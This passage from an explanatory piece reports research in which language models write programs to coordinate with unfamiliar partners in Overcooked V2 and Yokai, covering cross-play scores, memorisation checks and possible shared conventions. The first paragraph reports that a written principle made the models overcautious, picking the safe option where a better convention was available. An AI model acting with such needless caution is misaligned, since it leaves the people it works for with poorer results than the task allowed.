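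Hayler and colleagues also gave every model the same written principle, which was to avoid any signalling rule that an equivalent rule could replace. The models then consistently removed the barrier. But the principle also made them too cautious, and they kept choosing the safe option in games where they could have formed a convention during play.

Later models and testing both helped improve the results in November. Programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote in a single attempt still beat the strongest earlier learning method in nine of ten environments. Testing and revising the programs raised the average cross-play score above that of the first version in all 30 comparisons across three models. Weaker models still fail at the hardest tasks. For example, programs by GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 8 and 4 points in the two test-time layouts.

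Chirra and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised the benchmark. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six Overcooked V2 layouts or describe how to coordinate in them, yet its programs beat every earlier method. Claude Fable 5.1 named all six, but no model could draw a layout exactly. The researchers also designed two new kitchens, where GPT-6 Astra's programs averaged 66 and 77 points in cross-play and networks trained by self-play averaged 31 and 36. Pairs of programs written by different companies' models also beat the best earlier cross-play scores in every Overcooked V2 and Yokai setting tested.

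These tests make memorised solutions an unlikely explanation. They do much less to rule out a shared sense of what is natural, which a model could apply as easily to a new kitchen as to a familiar one, and which models from different companies could have in common. The published code contains some likely examples of choices based on such a sense. One Claude Fable 5.1 program stands on the left for the first recipe and on the right for the second, and another uses the top counter for the first recipe. A GPT-6 Astra program starts with a code described in its comments as "spatially aligned".

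Another experiment counts against the strongest form of the objection, that shared training alone makes the programs compatible. Chirra and colleagues asked the same models to maximise their score in self-play instead of with strangers. The more capable models then wrote programs with higher self-play scores but a larger drop in cross-play. If shared training were enough, changing the goal should have made little difference. The models seem to choose between specialised conventions and ones that a stranger might follow, though shared training may still help them guess what a stranger would follow.

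The researchers don't say how large that contribution is, and they point out that people also rely on a shared understanding of actions when they work with strangers. The source of the compatibility may not matter for a team of similar language models, but it does for partners who learned in another way. One way to estimate the contribution would be to renumber the recipes and mirror the kitchen for only one of the two authors, much as Other-Play does in training. Programs that depended on a common starting signal would then misunderstand each other at first, and their scores would show how well they recover.
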